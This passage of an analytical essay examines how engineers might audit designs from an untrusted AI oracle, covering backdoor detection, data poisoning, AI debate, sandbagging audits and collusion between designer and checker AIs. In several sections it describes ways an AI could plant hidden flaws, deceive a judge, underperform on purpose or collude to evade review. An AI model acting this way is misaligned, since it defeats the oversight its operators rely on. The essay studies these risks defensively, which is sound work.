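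Goldwasser and colleagues consider several remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. In their second result, the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Engineers who run the training themselves with their own random numbers would block that attack. This strengthens the case for a recipe over finished weights, though the recipe itself could still be bad. The backdoors in the first result can survive a little further training of the finished network. The engineers could also add random noise to each input so that a tiny alteration no longer matters. This works only if they know roughly how large the alteration is, and an attacker who expects the noise can prepare a larger one. Enough noise also makes the network useless for honest orders.

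### Catching a trigger when it arrives

The engineers might not need to find a backdoor in advance if they could recognise the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function *f* with yes-or-no answers.
2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a small fraction *ε* of inputs.
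4. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. A defender with unlimited computing power can almost always win if and only if *ε* is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect function's answers, then takes a vote of the models on the input in question. The samples usually miss the rare inputs on which the backdoor matters, so the vote usually matches the original function's answer. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the defender flags the input.

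A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For programs in general, the defender can do little better than guess if one-way functions and the general form of obfuscation exist.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. The defender only has to notice when an input ends up unusually deep in the tree, and this check takes no longer than running the tree. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints and every combination of answers is equally likely. An endpoint 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so all the endpoints at that depth or below together receive at most about one in a thousand. A backdoor has to affect very few inputs, so its trigger must reach a deep endpoint in either the original tree or the altered one. The trigger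 is chosen at random, so it will rarely reach a deep endpoint in the original and will usually reach one in the altered tree, where the defender can notice it.

This is good evidence for the holder's policy, because it shows that a readable kind of design can make a backdoor easy to catch. If the laboratory's purchasing rule were a tree, the agent could hold any order that ended at a very deep endpoint and call the director. This would cause some false alarms, probably more than one in a thousand, because real orders are not evenly spread.

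The theorem depends heavily on the trigger being chosen at random. An oracle that planted a backdoor would choose its own trigger, such as the first week in which all six engineers were on holiday. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plain-language commentary from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work was done, acknowledges this problem for AI systems that behave well in training and plan to behave badly later. A defender who trains new models could also reproduce whatever caused the bad behaviour. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained may help where inspecting the finished model fails, which is another reason for the engineers to run the training and keep its records.

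For some tasks, the engineers can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether they can do this depends on the pattern of the correct answers, not on the model's internals. The simplest case is a quantity *f* for which *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). To find *f*(*x*), the engineers can choose a random *r*, ask the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtract. The model never receives *x* itself, so a trigger in *x* has no effect. Some shipping charges might follow such a pattern, but the value of an experiment surely doesn't.

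### Flaws that enter through data

If the engineers train the network themselves, the oracle can still influence it through any data it supplies. The simplest attack is to label some examples according to a secret rule, such as marking certain orders as good whenever the rule applies. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a rule can't be as hard to recover as a cryptographic key. A training program that can install the rule from 5,000 labelled examples has learned it from those examples, so an auditor with the same program and 5,000 labelled examples can learn it equally well. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the auditor could learn any rule that worked for the attacker.

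The auditor needs inputs labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. These are hard to get, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. Kaneko also excludes flaws that enter through specially crafted inputs, the random numbers or the weights. An oracle that writes the training data chooses the inputs as well as the labels, so the theorem may not apply to it.

People could read the data before using it, but a network learns from patterns across thousands of examples, each of which may look harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. The engineers would do better to use the laboratory's own records, although that limits the agent to what it can learn from them.

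### When the oracle can try again

Suppose an audit catches 90% of flawed designs. A single flawed design passes 10% of the time. If the holder rejects it and asks for another, the oracle gets a second chance, and so on. The probability that at least one of *n* flawed designs passes is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If an audit catches 90% of flawed designs and the AI submits ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. If the audit catches 99%, the chance is about 10% for ten flawed designs and about 50% for 69. These figures assume that each design has an independent chance of passing. If the engineers explain each rejection, the AI can learn what they look for, and its later flawed designs should pass more often than these figures suggest.

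Yudkowsky argues in item 27 of *AGI Ruin* that when people optimise an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly get better thoughts and partly get bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The same applies to designs. Suppose nine in ten flawed designs have an obvious flaw, which the audit catches 99% of the time, and the tenth has a subtle one, which it catches 10% of the time. The audit catches about 90% of flawed designs overall, but about 91% of those it misses have a subtle flaw. If the engineers run the same audit again on the missed designs, it will catch only 18% of them.

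A rejection should therefore make the holder more suspicious of the oracle as well as of the design. Suppose the holder thinks there is a 10% chance that the oracle always sends flawed designs, and that otherwise it sends one by accident 20% of the time. Suppose also that the engineers never reject a sound design. The chance that the oracle always sends flawed designs then rises to 36% after one rejection and 93% after three in a row, by which point the holder should stop asking it for designs.

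The demand for legibility makes these rejections less informative, because the engineers will also refuse sound designs that they can't follow. If they would reject 70% of a good oracle's designs for one reason or another, three rejections raise the chance that the oracle is bad only from 10% to 19%. It helps to record separately which designs had a real flaw and which were too hard to read.

The holder can also limit the number of designs in advance, perhaps to three, and keep some tests secret until the end. If the final design fails a secret test, the holder abandons the project instead of asking for a repair, because asking for one would select for designs that pass that test too. An honest mistake could therefore waste three months of work.

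### Giving the oracle less room

Strict coding rules remove places where a flaw could be hidden. Rules for C from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can confirm. They also forbid functions that call themselves and programs that claim more memory after they have started. Checking tools can find many more bugs in programs that follow these rules. As an exception, the rules allow a single endless loop that waits for requests, which the laboratory agent would need.

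The rules make code longer and less flexible. For example, the agent might handle at most 500 open orders, and somebody would have to decide what happens to the 501st. The rules also don't prevent a loop from stopping on time but adding up the wrong orders.

Another approach limits how many choices the oracle has. If *k* different designs would all pass the audit, the oracle's choice among them can carry

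log₂ *k* bits

of information that serves its own purposes. With 1,024 acceptable designs, it has 10 bits. A design with 40 three-digit constants, any of which could take any value without the engineers objecting, leaves the oracle about 400 bits, as much as 50 characters of ordinary text. If the engineers require a derivation for all but two of the constants, about 20 bits remain. Refusing to answer is also a choice, so even if only one design is acceptable, the oracle still has one bit.

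A limit on length reduces the number of possible designs, provided it still leaves room for readable code. A canonical form, meaning one prescribed way to write each program, removes choices that don't affect behaviour. The engineers could fix the order of functions, the naming of variables and the layout, and have their own tool rewrite the design to match. The main drawback is that the engineers lose helpful names and comments unless they add them back themselves. The tool also can't remove every needless choice, because no general method can tell whether two programs always behave alike.

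### Choosing at random among acceptable designs

*How to safely use an optimizer*, a 2024 post by Simon Fischer, proposes taking most of the choice away from the oracle by chance. Let *S* be the set of acceptable designs and *D* the dangerous ones among them, which the oracle would pick for its own reasons. The holder uses a random hash function, a formula that gives every possible design a number from 0 to *m* − 1, and accepts only designs with the number 0. Each design then has a one in *m* chance of remaining available, so:

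- the chance that any dangerous design remains is at most |*D*| / *m*
- the expected number of acceptable designs that remain is |*S*| / *m*

Suppose there are a trillion acceptable designs, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and *m* is ten billion. Then about 100 acceptable designs remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in ten million. The engineers only have to check that the design is acceptable and has the right number, so they don't need to be able to recognise a dangerous one.

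The holder gets a typical acceptable design instead of the best one. In the earlier example, the average design completed 100 experiments a month and the best of a million completed about 149. If the engineers accept anything above 130, a random acceptable design completes about 133. The oracle also has to search much harder, because nearly all the good designs it finds will have the wrong number.

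The holder also has to choose *m* without knowing how many designs are acceptable or dangerous. If *m* is too large, no acceptable design remains. The holder may then be tempted to lower *m* and ask again, which Fischer warns could be very dangerous. An oracle that had a good answer could stay silent until *m* was low enough to let a dangerous design through. If *m* fell to 1,000 in the example, about one dangerous design would be available on average.

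The method depends on dangerous designs being rare. Fischer argues that a design is dangerous only if something optimised it for a bad purpose, and that highly optimised designs are rare. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that software is normally insecure. In his example, an oracle supplies a careful plan for curing cancer that includes an ordinary database. Nobody sets a password, and strangers copy the oracle from the database's backups. Nothing in the plan is malicious, but it omits a precaution that a great many acceptable plans would also omit, so choosing a plan at random would not help.

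Gwern also thinks a single binary choice could be enough to hide a flaw. An oracle choosing between two respectable databases might always pick the one with a history of weak default settings. Another commenter replied that this gives the oracle more than one bit. If only two complete designs remain after the random restriction, the oracle can choose between them, but it can't control whether they differ in their database.

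Fischer accepts that omissions are a danger but thinks they are much easier to guard against than a superhuman adversary. This seems right for the laboratory agent. Ordinary review is fairly good at finding a missing password but poor at finding a flaw designed to escape it. The random restriction is better suited to designed flaws than to omissions. Another reader doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for a "pivotal" task but thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks.

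### Separate designs and smaller parts

Barstad's 2022 posts collect ways to request things that are hard to fake. One is to request the same module from several AI systems, preferably by different methods, and compare the results. The engineers could run three purchasing modules on 10,000 simulated orders and investigate every disagreement. An oracle would have to get the same flaw into all three modules to hide it from this comparison.

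This takes three times the work, and sound modules will disagree whenever an order calls for judgement. Copies of one oracle may share the same blind spots or the same aims. Item 35 of *AGI Ruin* argues that even different AI systems could cooperate once they can reason about each other's code. Separate instances therefore protect better against accidents than against a superhuman oracle with a plan.

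If Barstad asks for a narrow program instead of an answer, the program should be as general as its task allows. A calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious, and so would a purchasing rule with a separate clause for one supplier. The engineers can ask for a simpler rule that covers that supplier and the others, and see whether anything stops working.

The system that proposes a part doesn't have to write its code. One tool could turn a plain description into code, and a different tool could turn the code back into a description. If the second description omits or adds something, engineers know where to look for a flaw. They can also require a proof that a simplified version of a program behaves exactly like the original, which avoids some of the difficulty of writing a specification. The simplified version would keep any flaw in the original, but might make it easier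 to see.

Barstad considers it an open question how far these methods can exclude hidden behaviour. Small parts make it riskier for the oracle to try repeatedly to hide a flaw. Suppose the agent has 200 parts and the engineers catch a flaw in any one of them 99% of the time. If the oracle put a flaw in every part, about two would pass, but the engineers would find the rest and stop trusting the oracle. Its best chance is probably to plant a single flaw, which would get through 1% of the time.

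Sound parts can also combine badly. One part might cancel any order that is more than a week late, and another might replace any cancelled order. Together they could leave the laboratory ordering the same reagent every week from a supplier who needs ten days to deliver it. A design with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs, and checking each pair for ten minutes would take about 3,300 hours, slightly more than the six engineers have. The holder would have to insist on a design in which most parts can't affect each other, and some good ways of running a laboratory probably don't divide up that way.

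## Can other AI systems audit what people cannot?

The engineers might not need to read a whole design if a second AI could lead them to its weakest part. The AI systems would find the small question that mattered, such as whether a certain function rounds a price up or down, and the engineers would judge only that. The second AI needs an incentive to look for faults, so the best-known proposal makes the two systems opponents.

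### Splitting a claim until a person can judge it

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. In its recursive form, the first AI makes a claim, such as "this agent never pays a supplier that isn't on the list", and splits it into subclaims that together would establish it. The opponent picks a subclaim to dispute. The first AI then splits that subclaim, and the two AIs repeat the process until the disputed point is small enough for a person to judge. Whichever AI is right about that point wins.

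*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large pull request. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a shared library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the laboratory's computers run a different version of the library. An engineer can check the version in a minute without reading the pull request.

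If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, the argument ends in a million small claims, and the engineer judges only one of them. An opponent who knows which one is wrong can reach it in six choices. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that two ideal debaters could lead a limited judge to the right answer on any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the solution takes. But their debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the mistake.

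### Mistakes that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on physics debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They had blocked several ways of cheating. For example, a debater could question a saved copy of the opponent, which made it hard for the opponent to change the meaning of an earlier statement. But they had no fix for one problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater would know the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

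Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds the factors of such numbers efficiently. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It picks a value X and splits the claim into two subclaims, that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger (apart from 1 and the number itself). The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but if it could reliably say which each time a range was split, it could factor the number. After 40 rounds of halving, there are about a trillion ranges, at most two of which contain a factor, so a judge who checked one at random would almost certainly find no error.

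Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could point out that nobody should expect to find the mistake in such an argument. They were more worried by the physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater rests its answer on a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many steps, it is either defending something true or relying on many false assumptions that sound reasonable.

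Suppose a neural network decides when the laboratory agent runs contamination checks, and the oracle claims that the network never skips a necessary check. The oracle splits this claim into 10,000 kinds of situation. A second AI has studied many networks trained in the same way and is almost certain that this one fails somewhere, but it can't identify where or turn its experience into an argument the engineers could follow. The engineers need three hours to check each kind of situation, so they can check 1,000 in their three months. If the network fails in only one kind, they have a 10% chance of finding the failure.

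An honest oracle with a sound network might present the same 10,000 situations and meet the same objection. The only difference is that every step the engineers checked would be right, instead of almost every step, as with the flawed network. If the engineers refused all arguments of this kind, they would lose the sound network too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would find its mistakes, either because it has few enough steps or because its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

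A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by requiring the first AI to write out the whole argument in advance. For the pull request, it would have to fully document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism. The debaters would have to produce all of it, even though the judge would read only a little.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to stop asking the opponent to find the mistake. In prover-estimator debate, each round has four steps:

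1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

A person judges the claim in the last round. Before that, the prover earns points by correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will contradict each other from one round to the next, and the estimator loses the same number of points.

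Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but not which one. The estimator can consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a very low chance. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, in which case the estimator's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the false subclaim, even though the estimator never finds it.

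An honest prover can still win. If the estimator gives a true subclaim a low probability, the prover keeps breaking that subclaim into smaller ones until the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges the last claim to be true. The points at stake increase each round, so the final gain is larger than all the earlier losses combined.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can withstand a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort, but the effort required depends heavily on the number of subclaims. If each claim splits into *q* subclaims, the effort in their theorem grows with 2^(3*q*). Each extra subclaim multiplies this factor by eight, and at ten subclaims it is about a billion. The oracle would therefore have to split its argument into only a few pieces at a time.

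### Stable arguments

The guarantee for an honest prover holds only if its argument is stable. For some number *ρ*, an argument is *ρ*-stable if the following holds for every probability *ε*:

If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*

This must hold however the errors are related. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to fail. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to fail as any one favourable study is to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4.

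An argument that needs all of its subclaims is much less stable. If one of ten subclaims, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 10. For the 10,000 situations with contamination checks, *ρ* is 10,000. Most of what the engineers want to know about the agent takes this form.

The engineers could ask for a design with a more stable safety argument. Suppose three separate controls guard against overspending, and the laboratory loses money only if two of them fail. If two fail at random, each control has a two-thirds chance of being one of them, so *ρ* is 1.5. A design that needed all three controls to work would have a *ρ* of 3. The extra controls would probably slow the agent down, and they wouldn't help if the oracle had put the same flaw in all three.

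Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that the AI systems supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the vaguer ones. This suits the laboratory agent fairly well. A machine-checked proof can depend on every step without becoming less reliable, because the checker verifies each one. The engineers could then use debate for questions such as whether the agent's choice of experiments is sensible.

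If the argument isn't stable, a dishonest prover still can't expect to win, but an honest one may lose, which leads the engineers to reject a sound design. This is why Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can stay safe by ignoring both kinds. In her view, the new rules don't solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed with her comment.

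Barnes may be too pessimistic about how often obfuscated arguments will be a problem, and she lists reasons for hope herself. Her human debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, and her method of building obfuscated arguments may not work for every question. Nobody has measured how many important claims have stable arguments.

The theory's main theorem, which is about how to catch mistakes in long arguments, has also needed a correction. According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier version had an error in the theorem caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error.

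### Newer rules and the first tests

The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, but the holder has only one design to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that work for each question. The first AI again splits its claim into subclaims. The opponent may object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and wins if it can show this. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

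Suppose the first AI says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, so picking one of the 66 at random finds a false subclaim about a quarter of the time. If the AI had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, one bad paper could overturn it, and the opponent would object to that instead of picking a paper. In general, the opponent picks a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/*ρ* at each level, so it follows a lie through *d* levels with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

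With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels, each debate has about one chance in 1,000 of catching a lie, so it would take about 3,070 debates to catch it with 95% probability. That is far better than checking all 9.5 billion small claims at the bottom of the argument, but if an engineer spent an hour judging the end of each debate, the judging would take up all of the team's three months. With a *ρ* of 1.5, 22 debates would be enough. If the opponent could predict the engineers' verdicts, it could also do the searching itself and show them only the mistake it found. If it found nothing, the engineers would have to trust that it had really looked.

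Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can do substantially better if they use human judgement only as a source of answers, without any knowledge of how people reach them. Consistent human mistakes are a problem for all these rules. If the engineers always believe claims that sound cheerful, an AI can win by making its claims sound cheerful, and Irving calls this a big issue.

A debater can also win honestly while pursuing another aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many sets of true statements may be enough to win, and that a debater can influence the judge's beliefs about other matters by choosing among them. They show that even if each round gives away only a little extra information, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The oracle could defend its design truthfully while drawing every example from the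 same instrument maker, until the engineers thought of that company as the safe choice. Holland and colleagues propose checking for slants that persist across rounds, which narrows the opportunity but doesn't remove it.

The first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes experiments using models with one, three and eight billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and did not steadily improve, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory, and they didn't test whether the method resists obfuscated arguments. They call the failure structural, but it is too early to tell whether it is, because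 the models were tiny by 2026 standards and the debates were shallow.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when one AI's judgements are used to train another, a simpler form of debate makes the trained model less likely to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The paper leaves for future work the two subjects the holder most needs to know about, which are deception and vague tasks with no automatic score.

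### Looking for planted aims

Researchers have also tested auditors by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking people or other AI systems to find it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, three of four human teams found the planted aim, which was to exploit flaws in the model's reward system. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it.

An exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute went much worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had been given odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. An auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours and could inspect the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly,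 missing one of the two underperforming models and accusing all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than coin flips would on average.

After the auditors trained the bad models on a single correct answer to a test question, the models performed at full strength. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably show which ones had been underperforming. As with some backdoors, removing a hidden behaviour may therefore be easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might be harder to fix than these models, which were trained to respond to a password.

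AI auditors are cheaper than human ones, and researchers can repeat a test as often as they like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could make ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

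The auditor found the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the suspect model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for looking inside the model did less well. In one case, such a tool pointed to the format of programming problems, a strong clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the auditor did not draw that conclusion.

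The results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The auditor's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool raised the rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points. The engineers wouldn't know which group an agent from the oracle resembled.

A "model organism" is a model that researchers have given a known fault in order to study it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that auditors succeed more often with model organisms that readily describe their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Success rates in these studies may therefore partly measure how readily the models describe their faults. An agent would presumably not describe a flaw that the oracle had designed to stay hidden.

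The experiment closest to the holder's audit concerns written work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert carried out research projects, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws. Human auditors had 90 minutes for each project, full records of the work and help from AI. They could barely tell the two kinds apart, and they fully identified a planted flaw only 17% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32%, although it couldn't run experiments and the people could.

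That is a good reason to use AI auditors, and to combine them with people, because the two groups found different flaws. But the best system missed most of what one human expert had hidden. Six engineers with three months could look far more closely than an auditor with 90 minutes, but they would also be checking the work of a far better designer.

### Would the AI systems cooperate with each other?

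An audit by a second AI doesn't help if that AI deliberately lets the oracle's flaws through. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the holder can readily prevent such collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones. Collusion is hardest among many different systems with opposing objectives, limited communication and one-off decisions, especially if a single defector can expose the plan. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer this arrangement, for instance because competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers.

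Using many critics helps a great deal if they are different from one another. Suppose each critic has only a 10% chance of reporting a flaw it has noticed. If 50 critics notice the same flaw and decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 0.5%. But if the 50 are copies of one system and all make the same decision, that chance is 90%.

Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent systems would find a way around such arrangements. Item 34 of *AGI Ruin* describes 20 superintelligences with different goals and predicts that they would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. People couldn't join the agreement, because they can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. In item 35's example, an AI designer secretly wants staples and an AI checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves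 its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve the design, and the two may never need to exchange a message. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new AI inside the design, and only a superhuman checker would see that this AI was there and would divide the winnings.

The example shows that separating the systems may not be enough, because the checker has to read the design, and the design can contain the offer. But the deal works only if the checker cares about the distant future and can verify what an unfamiliar system will do. A critic that treats each question as a separate task and cares only about finding faults would have no reason to accept half the universe. Yudkowsky would probably reply that nobody knows how to make sure a superintelligent critic has those traits.

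The holder could make collusion riskier by adding designs with known flaws to the oracle's. A critic that approved one of these would reveal that it was careless or dishonest. To collude without being caught, it would have to guess which designs were tests, though a superhuman critic might guess well.

Keeping the systems apart may be harder than it sounds. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents working in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board and coordinated efforts that lasted for days. This shows that developers can be wrong about whether their systems are isolated. It isn't evidence against Drexler, since the agents could communicate freely and were presumably very similar.

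Drexler's advice also conflicts with what debate requires. Irving says that prover-estimator debate works only if the estimator knows what the prover knows, and he would ensure this by using similar models and letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts. If the prover is a much stronger model, it can make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Two copies of the oracle would meet Irving's condition, but they would also be a small number of very similar systems in close communication, which is nearly the arrangement that Drexler says leads to collusion.

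The holder could instead use a range of weaker systems as critics. Yudkowsky says that a checker with only human intelligence couldn't verify the designer's commitment, so a weak enough critic couldn't take part in the deal he describes. It might still catch a good many flaws, as the small verifiers did after training on school mathematics. But a much stronger designer would also find this kind of critic the easiest to fool.

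## Would a holder pay the cost of legibility while rivals do not?

Even with help from other AI systems, the six engineers will sometimes reach a part of a design that they can't understand or check by testing. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano described the choice they would face. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody understands. People can approve the accelerator and see whether the consequences are good. If they refuse it, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

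"Permanently" may be too strong. Physicists might understand the argument after a few years of study, as the grandmasters came to understand some of AlphaZero's concepts, or a later oracle might find an accelerator that is easier to justify. Refusing would then mostly cause delay, which a holder without competitors could perhaps accept. But Christiano thinks competition is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because nobody can go slowly while others don't. He guesses that without competition the problem might be about a third as large, since most people would still want nicer things next year.

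Suppose a second laboratory has a similar oracle and starts using an unreadable agent the day it receives one. The holder would want to know how far its own laboratory would fall behind if it used a legible agent.

### Turning a cost into a delay

Researchers have measured how much accuracy is lost or how much extra computing power is needed when a system is made legible, and neither is easy to compare with a competitor's lead. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, provides a way to convert a cost into time. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. They estimate that the price falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

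Suppose a legible agent costs *k* times as much to run as an unreadable one that performs equally well. A holder who can spend only what competitors spend has to wait until the legible agent's cost has fallen by a factor of *k*. The cost falls by a factor of 13ᵗ in *t* years, so:

13ᵗ = *k*, which gives *t* = log *k* / log 13

If legibility raises the running cost by 10%, the holder trails rivals by only two weeks. If it doubles the cost, the delay is about three months, and if it multiplies the cost by ten, the delay is about eleven months.

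This conversion is valid only if *k* stays the same as the technology improves. If legible agents get cheaper more slowly than unreadable ones, the delay grows every year. The conversion also requires that a legible agent can match an unreadable one at some price. If no readable program can choose experiments as well as a network does, waiting for lower prices won't help. The formula covers only running costs, so it would understate the cost of a weight-sparse network, which needs far more computing power to train as well as to run.

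The budget also matters, because a holder who can pay *k* times as much doesn't have to trail at all. If the agent costs $2,000 a month to run and the laboratory spends $500,000 a month on everything else, a tenfold increase in the cost of the agent adds less than 4% to the laboratory's total costs. The delay is much more serious for a company whose main expense is running AI.

The rate of 13-fold a year is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses quality-adjusted posted prices for 3,208 models and finds a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about twofold. The delays below are calculated as if each rate held throughout the wait.

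| Yearly fall in price | Delay if legibility doubles the cost | Delay if it multiplies the cost by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, new level of performance) | 2 months | 6 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 3 months | 11 months |
| 5-fold to 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 4 to 5 months | 12 to 17 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years later) | 5 months | 18 months |
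| About 2-fold (Zhu) | 11 months | 38 months |

Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens while each token got cheaper. If that continued, a holder with a fixed budget would never catch up by waiting. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and that the price of these probably falls much more slowly. That is a problem for the holder, who wants a legible agent so that people can check it.

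The audit itself takes three months. At 13-fold a year, that is the same delay as a 1.9-fold increase in cost would cause. Cheaper computing doesn't shorten the audit, because engineers don't read any faster. An agent that took three months to audit and cost twice as much to run would be about six months behind. If the holder used each audited system to design the next, four generations of audits would take a year.

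### How close the competitors are

These delays are long compared with the gaps between AI developers in 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones. The best downloadable model on December 3, 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

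A company with the best closed model could therefore lose roughly its whole lead over Kimi if legibility doubled its running costs. If legibility multiplied them by ten, the company would fall well behind software that its customers could download. The comparison is rough because Raschka compares scores regardless of price. He also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer.

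By the same formula, a holder who is six months ahead can accept a 3.6-fold increase in cost for legibility before falling behind, and one who is a year ahead can accept a 13-fold increase. Having an oracle far more capable than any person doesn't guarantee such a lead, because others may have one nearly as good. Christiano expected the first developers of powerful AI to have only a small lead and to be unable to be very picky about how they use the AI. The gaps between public models in 2026 fit his prediction fairly well.

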